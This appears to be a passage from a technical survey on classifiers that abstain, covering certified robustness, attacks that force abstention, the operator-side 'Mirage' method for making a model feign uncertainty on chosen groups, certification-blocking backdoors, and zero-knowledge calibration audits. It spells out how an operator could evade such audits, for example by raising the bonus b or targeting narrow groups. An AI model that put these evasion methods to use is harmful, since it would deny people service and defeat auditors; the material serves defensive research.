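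However, the attacks in these tests were designed to change the label. The tests measured how well each system avoids accepting wrong answers, not whether it keeps accepting correct ones during an under-confidence attack. Sournac and colleagues want EV-AT to push attacked inputs towards rejection when the attack would cause an error, which protects integrity but reduces availability, and to keep accepting altered inputs whose labels stay correct. The attack used in training searches for any large shift in the evidence, including a loss of confidence, so EV-AT may also help against under-confidence attacks, but they did not test this.

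### When the operator is the attacker

An operator may want its own classifier to abstain on certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a group of applicants without openly refusing them. Its model labels them "uncertain", and the lender sends them through slow reviews or asks for more and more documents until they give up, so regulators see fewer outright refusals.

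*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention". It also warns that selective classifiers may abstain disproportionately on certain groups, which could give an operator an innocent explanation for a deliberate disparity.

Rabanser and colleagues show how to build such a model with an attack called Mirage. The operator chooses a region of inputs, such as loan applicants under a certain age. Outside the region, the model trains with the usual cross-entropy loss. Inside it, training pushes the model's probabilities towards a nearly even split that still favours the correct class:

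- The correct class gets b + (1 − b)/C.
- Every other class gets (1 − b)/C.

C is the number of classes, and b is a small bonus that keeps the correct class the most likely. With two classes and b = 0.2, the target is 60% for the correct class and 40% for the other. A system with an 80% threshold would abstain even though the model's label was correct. Unlike a backdoor that blocks certification, Mirage needs no added trigger, because people's own attributes place them in the region.

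The experiments covered image and tabular data. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The last column gives the gap in the bin where Mirage places its targets.

| Dataset | Target | Share of data | Accuracy on target, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in targeted bin |
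|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace (age groups) | White men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit (loan repayment) | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult (income) | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |

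Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset, so an accuracy audit would not detect the attack. Preserving accuracy requires the bonus b. When Rabanser and colleagues set b to zero, accuracy on willows fell to 6%.

### Auditing the confidence scores

An auditor could not detect Mirage by asking the operator to prove that it ran its model correctly, because the low confidence is the model's real output. Rabanser and colleagues prove that the owner of a standard feed-forward network can always add neurons that shift the network's scores in a chosen region without changing its outputs elsewhere.

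The proposed check, Confidential Guardian, tests for poor calibration instead. A well-calibrated model's answers at 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. In the credit experiment, Mirage's target was 60% confidence on applicants whose outcomes the model predicted correctly 94% of the time.

The operator may not want to reveal its model, so the check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

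1. The operator makes a cryptographic commitment to one model, so that it cannot substitute another during the audit.
2. It proves that it ran this model correctly on every example in a reference set.
3. It proves that it put each prediction in the right confidence bin.
4. It proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is within a public tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

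The check on individual bins matters because average calibration error can miss manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average error of 0.01 to 0.03, and the manipulated Credit and Adult models would both pass at the upper limit. The gaps in their targeted bins, 0.114 and 0.092, are easier to spot. But the published tables do not give the honest models' largest bin gaps, so it is unclear how many honest operators would fail a strict test. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation, because miscalibration can also be accidental.

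The time needed for checking depends on the size of the model. At the reported speeds on a laptop, checking the 9,000 reference examples for the credit model would take about an hour, while checking the 4,741 face images would take about 18 days.

The operator can make Mirage harder to detect by increasing b, which brings the targets' confidence closer to normal. With b = 0.8 on the credit data, the gap in the targeted bin fell from 0.114 to 0.042. But the targets' confidence scores then overlapped much more with everyone else's, so a threshold that rejected them would also reject many other applicants.

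### What the reference set can miss

The audit can detect a gap only among the people in its reference set. Suppose one bin contains 200 targeted applicants, for whom the classifier's confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 94%, and 200 other applicants, for whom confidence matches accuracy. The gap across the whole bin is 17 percentage points. If the reference set includes all 200 of the other applicants but only 20 of the targeted ones, the gap shrinks to about 3 points, which could be mistaken for ordinary error.

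When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted examples from the reference sets, detection became much less reliable. Even with all of them removed, the models remained slightly underconfident, probably because Mirage also affects inputs just outside the region. An operator could deliberately target a narrow combination of attributes that the auditor is unlikely to sample. An operator that saw the reference examples in advance could also train the model to be well calibrated on them, so the auditor should keep them secret until the operator has committed to a model.

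A calibration check also cannot detect that a model is bad at judging the targeted group. If an operator leaves out the information needed to assess certain applicants, the model may be right about them only 60% of the time and report 60% confidence. It would pass the check and still abstain on them. An auditor would have to compare accuracy between groups and find out why it is lower for one of them.

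### Would requiring a certificate stop the operator?

A regulator might allow a lender to abstain only when a certifier fails, not merely because confidence is low. Judging from how certificates work, this rule would probably move the abuse elsewhere rather than prevent it, though no published study appears to have tested it.

A certifier measures a model's robustness, but the operator decides how to train the model. The backdoor experiments by Lorenz and colleagues show that whoever controls training can keep answers correct while making certification fail on inputs with a chosen pattern, such as a white square. A lender could use an applicant's age or job as the pattern instead. If the lender uses a smoothed classifier with a minimum radius, it only has to train the base classifier so that the leading class's vote share for the targeted applicants stays below the level that the radius requires.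 The system then abstains on all of them, even when the leading class is correct.

The operator would also gain new settings, such as the required radius, the noise level and the certifier's time limit. Each affects who gets an answer, and there are ordinary technical reasons to set it high or low. If the certifier is incomplete, the operator can also blame abstentions on its loose bounds.

A certificate rule could make the abuse harder to detect. An auditor can see that 60% confidence is inconsistent with 94% accuracy, but accuracy doesn't imply any particular certified radius, so a model can be right about 94% of a group and certify none of those answers. The auditor would have to compare certification rates between groups and then show that a difference was not natural, which again requires a reference set that includes the targeted people.

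The regulator could choose the certifier and the radius, and require a zero-knowledge proof that the operator ran the check correctly. This would stop the operator from inventing certification failures, but the operator could still train a model on which they really occur. Regulating what happens after an abstention may be more effective. If the lender had to decide those cases as quickly as the others and could not ask for extra documents, labelling an applicant "uncertain" would no longer be an easy way to turn them away.

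## How is abstention counted when robustness is reported?

One set of test results can give a robustness score anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how the scorer treats abstentions. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 1,000 clean inputs and wants a certified radius of at least r. The results fall into five groups:

- 600 right answers with a radius of at least r
- 150 right answers with a smaller radius
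- 40 wrong answers with a radius of at least r
- 60 wrong answers with a smaller radius
- 150 abstentions

The table applies five scoring conventions to these results.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at r | Right answer with a radius of at least r | 1,000 inputs | 60% |
| Accuracy, abstentions as errors | Right answer with any radius | 1,000 inputs | 75% |
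| Accuracy among answers | Right answer with any radius | 850 answers | 88% |
| Certified robustness, ignoring labels | Any answer with a radius of at least r | 1,000 inputs | 64% |
| "Not wrong" | Right answer or abstention | 1,000 inputs | 90% |

Useless systems can score highly on some of these measures. A classifier that abstains on everything is never wrong, so it scores 100% on the last measure. One that always returns the same class has 100% certified robustness at any radius, because its output doesn't depend on the input.

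A system can also raise its accuracy among answers by declining more doubtful cases. If the developer made r a run-time requirement, the system would answer 640 inputs instead of 850 and get 600 of them right. Its accuracy among answers would rise from 88% to 94%, and its answer rate would fall from 85% to 64%.

### Conventions in the main papers

Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy at radius r, the fraction of inputs for which CERTIFY returns the right class with a radius above r. Abstentions and wrong answers therefore both count as failures. At a radius of zero, this is accuracy with abstentions counted as errors.

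For PREDICT, they list right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so a reader can calculate other measures. The next table gives such measures for their ImageNet results at σ = 0.25.

| Noisy copies | Accuracy, abstentions as errors | Accuracy among answers | "Not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 74% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 70% | 70% |

If abstentions count as errors, 10,000 copies give the best result, but 100 copies are best on the other two measures. The choice depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than an abstention, which none of these measures shows.

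Mehra and colleagues, who poisoned training data to shrink certificates, report the average certified radius and the share of inputs certified correctly with a radius above zero. Neither measure distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions. On the invented test set, the share would be 75%, assuming every right answer has a positive radius.

Lorenz and colleagues, who planted backdoors that make certification fail, report how often the certifier succeeds, whether or not the network's answer is right, which would give 64%. They report accuracy separately, but the two figures don't determine how often the network is both right and certified. With 75% accuracy and a 64% certification rate, that share could be anywhere from 39% to 64%.

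The three papers would therefore report 60%, 75% and 64% for the same classifier, and a reader cannot compare their certification rates directly.

### What certified accuracy leaves out

Certified accuracy is a strict measure, but it does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose three systems each answer 600 of 1,000 inputs correctly with a radius of at least r. On the other 400, one gives wrong answers, one abstains, and one gives right answers with smaller radii. All three have a certified accuracy of 60% at radius r.

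An operator would treat these systems differently. The first makes 400 errors that may go unnoticed. The second sends 400 cases to the fallback, which may be more than it can handle. The third makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker may be able to change 400 of its answers.

Certified accuracy also does not limit how often an attacker can force an abstention. It is a lower bound on the accuracy of the ideal smoothed classifier under attack, apart from the small chance of false certificates. A deployed system instead estimates the vote shares from a sample, and the distance within which it is assured to answer is shorter than its certified radius.

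Suppose σ = 0.25, r = 0.5 and the base classifier is linear. If all 600 certified inputs have a radius of 0.51, certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. An attacker who moves each of these inputs by 0.5 towards the boundary reduces its radius to 0.01 and the leading class's vote share to about 51.6%. With 1,000 noisy copies, PREDICT then abstains about 99% of the time. The certificates are still true, but the system answers almost none of the 600 inputs, so guaranteeing an answer rate requires a separate proof.

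### Should refusing an altered input count as a success?

Some researchers argue that a classifier should not be penalised for abstaining on an altered input. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, describe a medical model that flags a possible attack and requests more tests. Similarly, a self-driving car could avoid an object it cannot identify, come to a controlled stop or signal a person to take over. These outcomes are much better than a wrong answer, and they only require the model to detect its own uncertainty.

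Laidlaw and Feizi measure two kinds of error:

- Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can change by up to ε so that the classifier returns a wrong class.

The score to minimise is natural error plus λ times adversarial error, where a larger λ puts more weight on resisting attacks. A classifier that always abstains has no adversarial error but 100% natural error, so the score penalises constant abstention.

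Their simplest method abstains on any input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. It estimates this distance by attacking each input as it arrives. A second method, called CARL, trains the network with an extra "abstain" class. One version uses this loss on altered images:

−log(p_y + p_abstain),

where p_y is the probability of the right class and p_abstain is the probability of abstaining. The loss depends only on their sum. If a network gives 10% to the right class and 89% to "abstain", its loss is the same as if it gave 99% to the right class. This term therefore gives the network no reason to prefer a right answer to an abstention on altered images.

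The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. The last column gives the share of images on which at least one of the attacks tried caused a wrong answer.

| Method | Clean: right | Clean: abstained | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstain within 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
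| Abstain within 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

With λ = 4, CARL is right on 99% of the clean images it answers, and the attacks cause a wrong answer on only 13.9% of images. But it abstains on 45% of clean images, which few operators could accept.

None of these columns shows how often an attacker can force an abstention, but the table allows a rough estimate for the method that abstains within 4/255 of the boundary. This method classifies 62.9% of clean images correctly, and the figure falls to 49.7% when the abstention distance doubles to 8/255. About 13% of the images must therefore lie between 4/255 and 8/255 from the boundary. An attacker limited to changes of 4/255 could push all of these into the abstention zone, and an attacker allowed the full 8/255 could push even more. Laidlaw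 and Feizi's scoring counts none of these forced abstentions as errors.

### Penalising refusals of barely changed inputs

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that a fragile system can look robust if its rejections are not penalized. If a self-driving system rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, it may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to intervene.

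The main example is CCAT, an earlier method that trains a network to have low confidence on altered images and then abstains when confidence is low. On MNIST, CCAT abstained on only 1.82% of clean images. Its robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel was 75.5% when abstaining on an altered image counted as a success. But for 99.3% of the test images, an attacker could make CCAT abstain with a change of at most 0.02 per pixel.

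Chen and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on the size of the change. For each input x, the attacker chooses the altered version x′ within ε that causes the greatest loss:

- A wrong answer costs 1.
- A right answer costs 0.
- A refusal costs ℓ(d), where d is the distance between x and x′.

The total robust loss is the average of these worst cases over the test set. The function ℓ never increases with d, so refusing a barely changed input adds at least as much loss as refusing a heavily changed one. Chen and colleagues test two forms of ℓ. The step loss is 1 for d up to a chosen fraction of ε and 0 beyond it. The ramp loss is (1 − d/ε)^t, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, faster for larger t.

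The table shows the loss for an input on which an attacker can force a refusal but never a wrong answer. The loss depends on the size of the smallest change that forces a refusal.

| Scoring rule | Refusal forced at 0.05ε | Refusal forced at 0.3ε |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing altered inputs is free | 0 | 0 |
| Step loss, penalty up to 0.1ε | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp loss, t = 4 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Ramp loss, t = 2 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
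| Every refusal is an error | 1 | 1 |

Because a developer may not know which penalty will suit an application, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve. Each point gives the error rate when wrong answers count as errors for input changes of up to ε and refusals count as errors for changes of up to sε. The curve runs from s = 0, where the only refusals that count are those of clean inputs, to s = 1, where every refusal counts. The loss under any ramp penalty is a weighted average of the error rates on this curve.

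They also prove a bound on the error for classifiers with two classes. Take a classifier that always answers, and make it abstain on any input within δε of its decision boundary. At point s on the curve, the error is at most the share of clean inputs that the original classifier gets wrong or that lie within

max((s + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

of its boundary. The first quantity covers forced refusals and follows from the same reasoning as the 2ε rule, with a check at δε and an attack of size sε. The second covers wrong answers, since the attacker must cross the boundary and then get δε beyond it.

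A smaller check can offer some protection against both wrong answers and forced refusals. Suppose the original classifier gets every clean input right and each of these inputs is at least 0.75ε from its boundary. With δ = 0.25, no attack within ε can cause a wrong answer, and no change smaller than 0.5ε can force a refusal. Without the check, an attacker could cause a wrong answer on every input between 0.75ε and ε from the boundary.

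### How the penalty changes the results

Chen and colleagues' method, CPR, searches for a small further change to each incoming image that would alter the label, and refuses the image if it finds one. The search is an ordinary attack of 10 or 20 steps, so a failed search does not prove that the image is robust. The search radius is well below ε. On MNIST, the radius is 0.1 and ε is 0.3.

The attacks designed to test forced refusals aim to cause a refusal instead of a wrong answer. On most datasets, the most effective one lowers the network's confidence, which makes CPR's own search more likely to find a different label.

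The next table gives the total robust loss (lower is better) on 1,000 test images from each dataset. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. "TRADES + confidence" refuses images when its confidence is low, while "TRADES + CPR" uses the search described above.

| Images and attack limit | Method | Refusing altered images is free | Step loss, penalty up to 0.05ε | Ramp loss, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
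| MNIST, 0.3 | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TRADES + confidence | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TRADES + CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | TRADES + confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | TRADES + CPR | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES + confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
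| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES + CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

At a limit of 0.4 on MNIST, CCAT looks far better than TRADES with a confidence threshold if refusals are not penalised. Penalising refusals of inputs changed by up to 0.02 per pixel removes almost all of that advantage. CPR has the lowest loss in most comparisons, but at a limit of 0.3 its loss is higher than that of TRADES with a confidence threshold under the ramp loss with t = 2. Chen and colleagues explain that MNIST digits with small changes are easy to classify correctly, while CPR tends to refuse digits with large changes, and this ramp loss penalises those refusals more heavily than the other losses do.

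These losses depend on the attacks used to measure them, and a stronger attack might raise them by finding more forced refusals or wrong answers.

### Which scoring rule fits which system

The disagreement is partly about who needs the answer. If a criminal submits altered malware to a scanner, refusing to approve the file hurts only the criminal, provided reviewers can handle the extra files. Laidlaw and Feizi's scoring suits this case. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign, each refusal deprives innocent drivers of an answer they need. Counting these refusals as successes would leave that harm out of the score.

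Chen and colleagues' penalty covers part of that harm, but it decreases as the change gets larger. This makes sense if the aim is to measure avoidable refusals, because a good classifier should handle small changes and may have no safe answer for large ones. But the harm to the operator doesn't depend on the size of the change. A reviewer spends as long on a case whether the attacker changed each pixel by 0.02 or 0.3, and a car that stops blocks the road either way.

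For an availability attack, a fixed penalty for each forced abstention may be more suitable than one that varies with the size of the change to the input. The definition of total robust loss allows this. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a human review has a loss of 0.05, every input on which the attacker can force a review but not a wrong answer adds 0.05, whatever the size of the change. A fixed penalty is still too simple when the fallback has limited capacity, because an extra case does more harm once the queue is full.

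### Two recent cases where the count matters

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (July 2026) compares adding noise to every traffic feature with adding it only to the features an attacker can directly control. With LLaMA3-8B on the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, the second method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from 4% to 76%.

The table splits each result into three groups. The last column is what remains after subtracting the two published figures from 100%.

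| Dataset and model | Features with noise | Abstained | Right, radius of at least 0.05 | Wrong, or smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | All | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B | Controllable only | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | All | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3-8B | Controllable only | 60% | 10% | 30% |

On CIC-IDS-2018, fewer abstentions account for 60 of the 72 points. With noise on all features, the system seldom answered, and this was a bigger problem than wrong answers.

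On RT-IoT2022, the two methods have almost the same certified accuracy, but the narrower noise made the system abstain on 60% of the samples instead of 27%. An operator who compared only their certified accuracy would not know that one method sends more than twice as many cases to the fallback.

The 72-point gap also overstates the benefit of the narrower noise. Both methods used a model trained with noise on only the controllable features, so its training did not include noise on the others. A separate model trained with noise on every feature reached 57% certified accuracy, which shrank the gap to 19 points. With Qwen3-8B, the corresponding gap was 4 points. On a third dataset, HIKARI-2021, ordinary smoothing with matched training did better than the narrower noise with LLaMA3-8B, at 99% compared with 82%.

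The paper also reports "smooth accuracy", which scores the leading class even on samples where the system abstains. For LLaMA3-8B on RT-IoT2022 with the narrower noise, smooth accuracy was 36% and the abstention rate was 78%. The system answered at most 22% of the samples, so for at least 14%, the leading class was right but the user got no answer.

Changing the number of noisy copies can also affect abstention much more than certified accuracy. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, increasing the number from 200 to 1,000 lowered the abstention rate from 23.1% to 17.5% but raised certified accuracy by only 0.6 points.

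An operator can't use any of these rates to predict how many cases a real network would send for review, because the test sets contain roughly equal numbers of samples from each traffic class, while normal traffic usually far outnumbers attacks. To make that prediction, the operator would need the abstention rate for each class and the expected mix of traffic.

In the second case, *Robust Privacy* (January 2026) proposes that certificates can hide details of a user's input. If a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of the user's, an observer who sees only the answer cannot tell which of those inputs the user submitted. The paper uses two protocols, one that permits abstention and one that does not.

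In the first experiment, an attacker tries to infer a patient's age from a health classifier's answer. The researchers count abstentions here because leaving out inputs without a certificate would overstate the guarantee. With 1,000 noisy copies, the abstention rate rose from 0.09% at σ = 0.1 to 8.12% at σ = 1.0. With 5,000 copies, the rate at σ = 1.0 was 3.63%.

In the second experiment, an attacker tries to reconstruct faces that resemble a model's training data by submitting many images and watching how the answers change. The smoothed classifier always returns its leading class, so refusals cannot explain any drop in the attack's success. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 and 100 copies still cut the success rate from 73% to 4%.

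Each choice suits the claim being tested, but the results describe two different systems. The age experiment reports certified radii for a system that can abstain, while the face experiment measures resistance to an attack on a system that issues no certificates and never abstains. A deployed service that abstained might be harder to attack because it would answer fewer queries, or easier because its abstentions would help the attacker locate boundaries.

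The scoring rule also affects whether more noisy copies improve accuracy on answered inputs in the age experiment. At σ = 1.0, raising the number of copies from 1,000 to 5,000 increased reported test accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21%. Accuracy on answered inputs rose if those figures exclude abstentions, but fell from about 89% to 87% if they count abstentions as errors.

### Error rates among answered inputs

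PREDICT's error allowance α applies to all attempts, including those that end in abstention. Among the attempts that produce an answer, the corresponding bound is

α / (answer rate).

With α = 0.001 and an answer rate of 85%, at most about 0.12% of answers are expected to differ from the smoothed classifier's choice. If an attacker lowers the answer rate to 1%, the bound rises to 10%. The guarantee still holds over all attempts, but the few answers returned may be much less reliable.

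This can happen near a tie. Suppose there are two classes, the leading class has a true vote share of 51%, and PREDICT uses 100 noisy copies. PREDICT answers about 0.11% of the time, and about 19% of those answers are wrong. If the system reruns PREDICT until it gets an answer, its error rate on that input is about 19%, not 0.1%.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a different kind of test. Its method checks whether an AI agent's software tool still behaves as it did when it was approved. The method sends the tool test inputs, compares the responses with stored ones, and abstains if the match is unclear. In one experiment with a 5% error allowance, it reached a decision in 78.4% of checks when the genuine tool was available. The 5% allowance over all checks therefore corresponds to a bound of about 6.4% over the checks that reached a decision, although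 the method made no errors in that experiment.

In another experiment, an altered tool had replaced the genuine one, so the only correct response was to abstain. The method accepted the replacement in 0.6% of checks. Its error rate was therefore low over all checks, but 100% over the checks where it did not abstain.

CERTIFY similarly limits but does not eliminate the probability of a false certificate, so Cohen and colleagues call their published figures "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction. If CERTIFY certifies 600 of 1,000 inputs correctly with α = 0.001, then with 99.9% confidence the ideal smoothed classifier is correct and robust on at least 59.4% of them. The correction matters more when few inputs pass. If CERTIFY certifies only 40 correctly, the lower bound is 3.3% instead of 4%, a relative drop of about a sixth.

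None of these bounds covers mistakes by the smoothed classifier itself. In the invented test set, about 12% of the answers (100 of 850) are wrong even if every answer matches the smoothed classifier's choice.

### Figures that a report should give

A report on a classifier that can abstain should give enough information for readers to apply their own scoring rule:

1. The five counts from the start of this section, for clean inputs. In the example these are 600, 150, 40, 60 and 150, and all five measures follow from them.
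2. The same counts under an attack designed to cause wrong answers and, separately, under one designed to force abstentions, with the size limit for each. An attack that looks only for wrong answers may miss many forced abstentions.
3. Any proven lower bound on the answer rate under attack, kept separate from the measured rate.
4. The answer rate and the error rate among answers for each class, along with the mix of classes in the test set.
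5. The procedure that decides when to abstain, including the noise level, the number of noisy copies, α, any minimum radius, and whether the system tries again after an abstention.
6. What the fallback does with an abstained input, how often it is right on such inputs, and how many it can handle in a given time.

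## Can a limit be proved on how often a system is forced to abstain?

Lorenz and colleagues, whose backdoors make certification fail, call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For small changes to live inputs, a developer can already calculate such a guarantee from ordinary certification results. Suppose a system answers only when the certified radius is at least r, and an attacker can move each input by up to d. By the 2ε rule, if the classifier gets an input right with a certified radius of at least r + d before the attack, the input keeps its correct answer during it. The certified accuracy at r + d is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that still get a correct answer. When r and d are equal, this bound is the certified accuracy at 2r.

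### Guaranteed answer rates on ImageNet

The table shows this rule applied to the ImageNet results of Cohen et al. and Sun et al., with the attack size equal to the required radius. It does not account for sampling error in the live check.

| Results from | Classifier | Required radius and attack size | Right answers, no attack | Guaranteed right answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 49% | 0% |
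| Cohen and colleagues | σ = 0.50 | 0.5 | 46% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | σ = 1.00 | 1.0 | 33% | 19% |
| Sun and colleagues | One noise level, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | One noise level, σ = 1.0 | 1.0 | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Dual smoothing | 0.5 | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Dual smoothing | 1.0 | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Multiscale | 0.5 | 55.8% | 41.0% |
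| Sun and colleagues | Multiscale | 1.0 | 41.0% | 25.2% |

The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists the 19% at a radius of 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but their detailed results list it under σ = 1.00. The detailed results must be right, because 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 1.9 at σ = 0.50.

A developer who wants guaranteed answers may need to choose a different noise level. At a required radius of 0.5, σ = 0.25 gives the most correct answers without an attack but guarantees none under attack. It guarantees none because too few noisy copies of each image were sampled. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at this noise level would take at least 218,000 copies, all with the same label. The result therefore does not prove that an attacker could force an abstention on every image.

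Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing method chooses a noise level for each image. Its certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise and one for the class. Moving the image by d shrinks each radius by at most d, so the rule still applies. At a required radius of 1.0, dual smoothing's certified accuracy without an attack is 7 percentage points higher than that of the older Multiscale method. But if the rule also holds for Multiscale, dual smoothing's guaranteed rate is 8 points lower, and comparing only certified accuracy at 1.0 would favour the method with the weaker guarantee.

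The required radius and the attack size can also differ. With σ = 1.00 and attacks of up to 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' classifier has these rates:

- With no minimum radius, it is right on 44% of clean images and guarantees 33% under attack.
- With a minimum of 0.5, it is right on 38% and guarantees 26%.
- With a minimum of 1.0, it is right on 33% and guarantees 19%.

Only the last setting also ensures that the attack cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one on any image. This protection lowers the share of guaranteed answers by 14 points.

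Sampling error lowers these rates slightly if the live system uses many copies. At σ = 1.00 and a required radius of 1.0, an image needs an extra radius of about 0.03 to pass the check 99% of the time with 100,000 copies, and about 0.28 with 1,000 copies. The estimate for future images is also uncertain because Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 test images. The 95% confidence interval for the 19% figure is about 16% to 23%.

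For most of these systems, failures on clean inputs are a bigger problem than those an attack can add. At σ = 0.50 and a required radius of 0.5, 54% of clean images get an abstention or a wrong answer. An attack of size 0.5 can raise that to at most 63%. A fallback that can handle the ordinary load would need only a little more capacity to handle the attack.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker alters genuine inputs and cannot choose which inputs arrive. An attacker who submits their own images can pick ones that always fail the check. The guarantee also does not cover changes larger than d.

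### When the attacker can move an input any distance

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study an attacker who changes an input's feature vector, the list of numbers a neural network computes from the input. The attacker can move this vector any distance, but only within a randomly chosen line or higher-dimensional subspace.

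They prove that a classifier that always answers is vulnerable, however well separated the classes are. For at least one class, the attacker succeeds with a probability of nearly one half on almost every input. The argument has three steps:

1. Draw an enormous ball around the data, so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre by comparison.
2. The classifier divides the whole ball among its classes, so at least one class occupies no more than half of the volume.
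3. Take an input from that class and move it in a random direction by a suitable distance. It lands at an almost uniformly random point in the ball, and about half the time or more, that point belongs to another class.

Abstention removes the second step, because most of the ball can belong to no class. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule that returns the class of the closest training example if its distance from the input is less than a threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker has to move the input within τ of a training example from another class.

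A random line is unlikely to pass that close to an example in a space with many dimensions. If the example is at distance D and τ is half of D, the line passes within τ of it with probability about 13% in three dimensions and 0.06% in ten. These probabilities can add up over many training examples, but at 100 dimensions each one is negligible.

The rule rarely abstains on clean inputs if the data form dense clusters. Balcan and colleagues assume that balls of radius τ/2 cover all but a fraction δ of each class, and that each ball contains enough of the data that the training set will probably include an example from every ball. Any input in a ball is then less than τ from a training example, so the rule answers on all but a fraction δ of clean inputs. With 1,000 balls that each hold 0.1% of the data, the chance that 20,000 training examples miss at least one ball is about two in a million.

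This limit does not cover attacked inputs. The training set is finite, so an attacker who can move a vector any distance along a line can always get it more than τ from every example, which makes the rule abstain. Balcan and colleagues prove that abstention can prevent wrong answers that no classifier that must always answer could prevent, but in their model the attacker can force an abstention every time.

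### The cost of a larger abstention region

A designer who accepts some abstention still has to decide how much. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove a trade-off between error on clean inputs (nominal error) and error on attacked inputs (adversarial error). It holds for any way of choosing the abstention region, given two classes and a fixed decision boundary. Like Laidlaw and Feizi, they count an abstention as an error on a clean input but not on an attacked one.

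Enlarging the abstention region raises nominal error and lowers adversarial error. The proof only needs to consider inputs in the added part of the region. Abstaining on a clean input counts as an error, so nominal error rises when correct answers become abstentions and doesn't change when wrong answers do. Adversarial error falls because wrong answers on attacked inputs become abstentions, which don't count as errors in that case.

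The table gives a one-dimensional example. The two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 and 2. The boundary is at 0, and the classifier abstains on inputs within γ of it. The attacker moves every input by 1 towards the other class.

| γ | Nominal error | Adversarial error | Attacked inputs that cause abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
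| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 47.7% |

Neither error includes the last column. With γ = 0.5, the classifier abstains on about 6% of clean inputs, and the attack raises that to 24%. For a given attack, enlarging the region can never lower the abstention rate, so the designer must also accept more forced abstentions to get more protection against wrong answers.

Under the theorem, enlarging the abstention region raises nominal error only if clean inputs fall in the added part. The theorem also compares a region only with a larger one that contains it, so moving the region or training a better classifier might reduce both errors. For one-dimensional inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues derive a condition for placing the region well. Extending it slightly must remove the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added nominal error at every edge.

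### Inputs that the attacker adds to a stream

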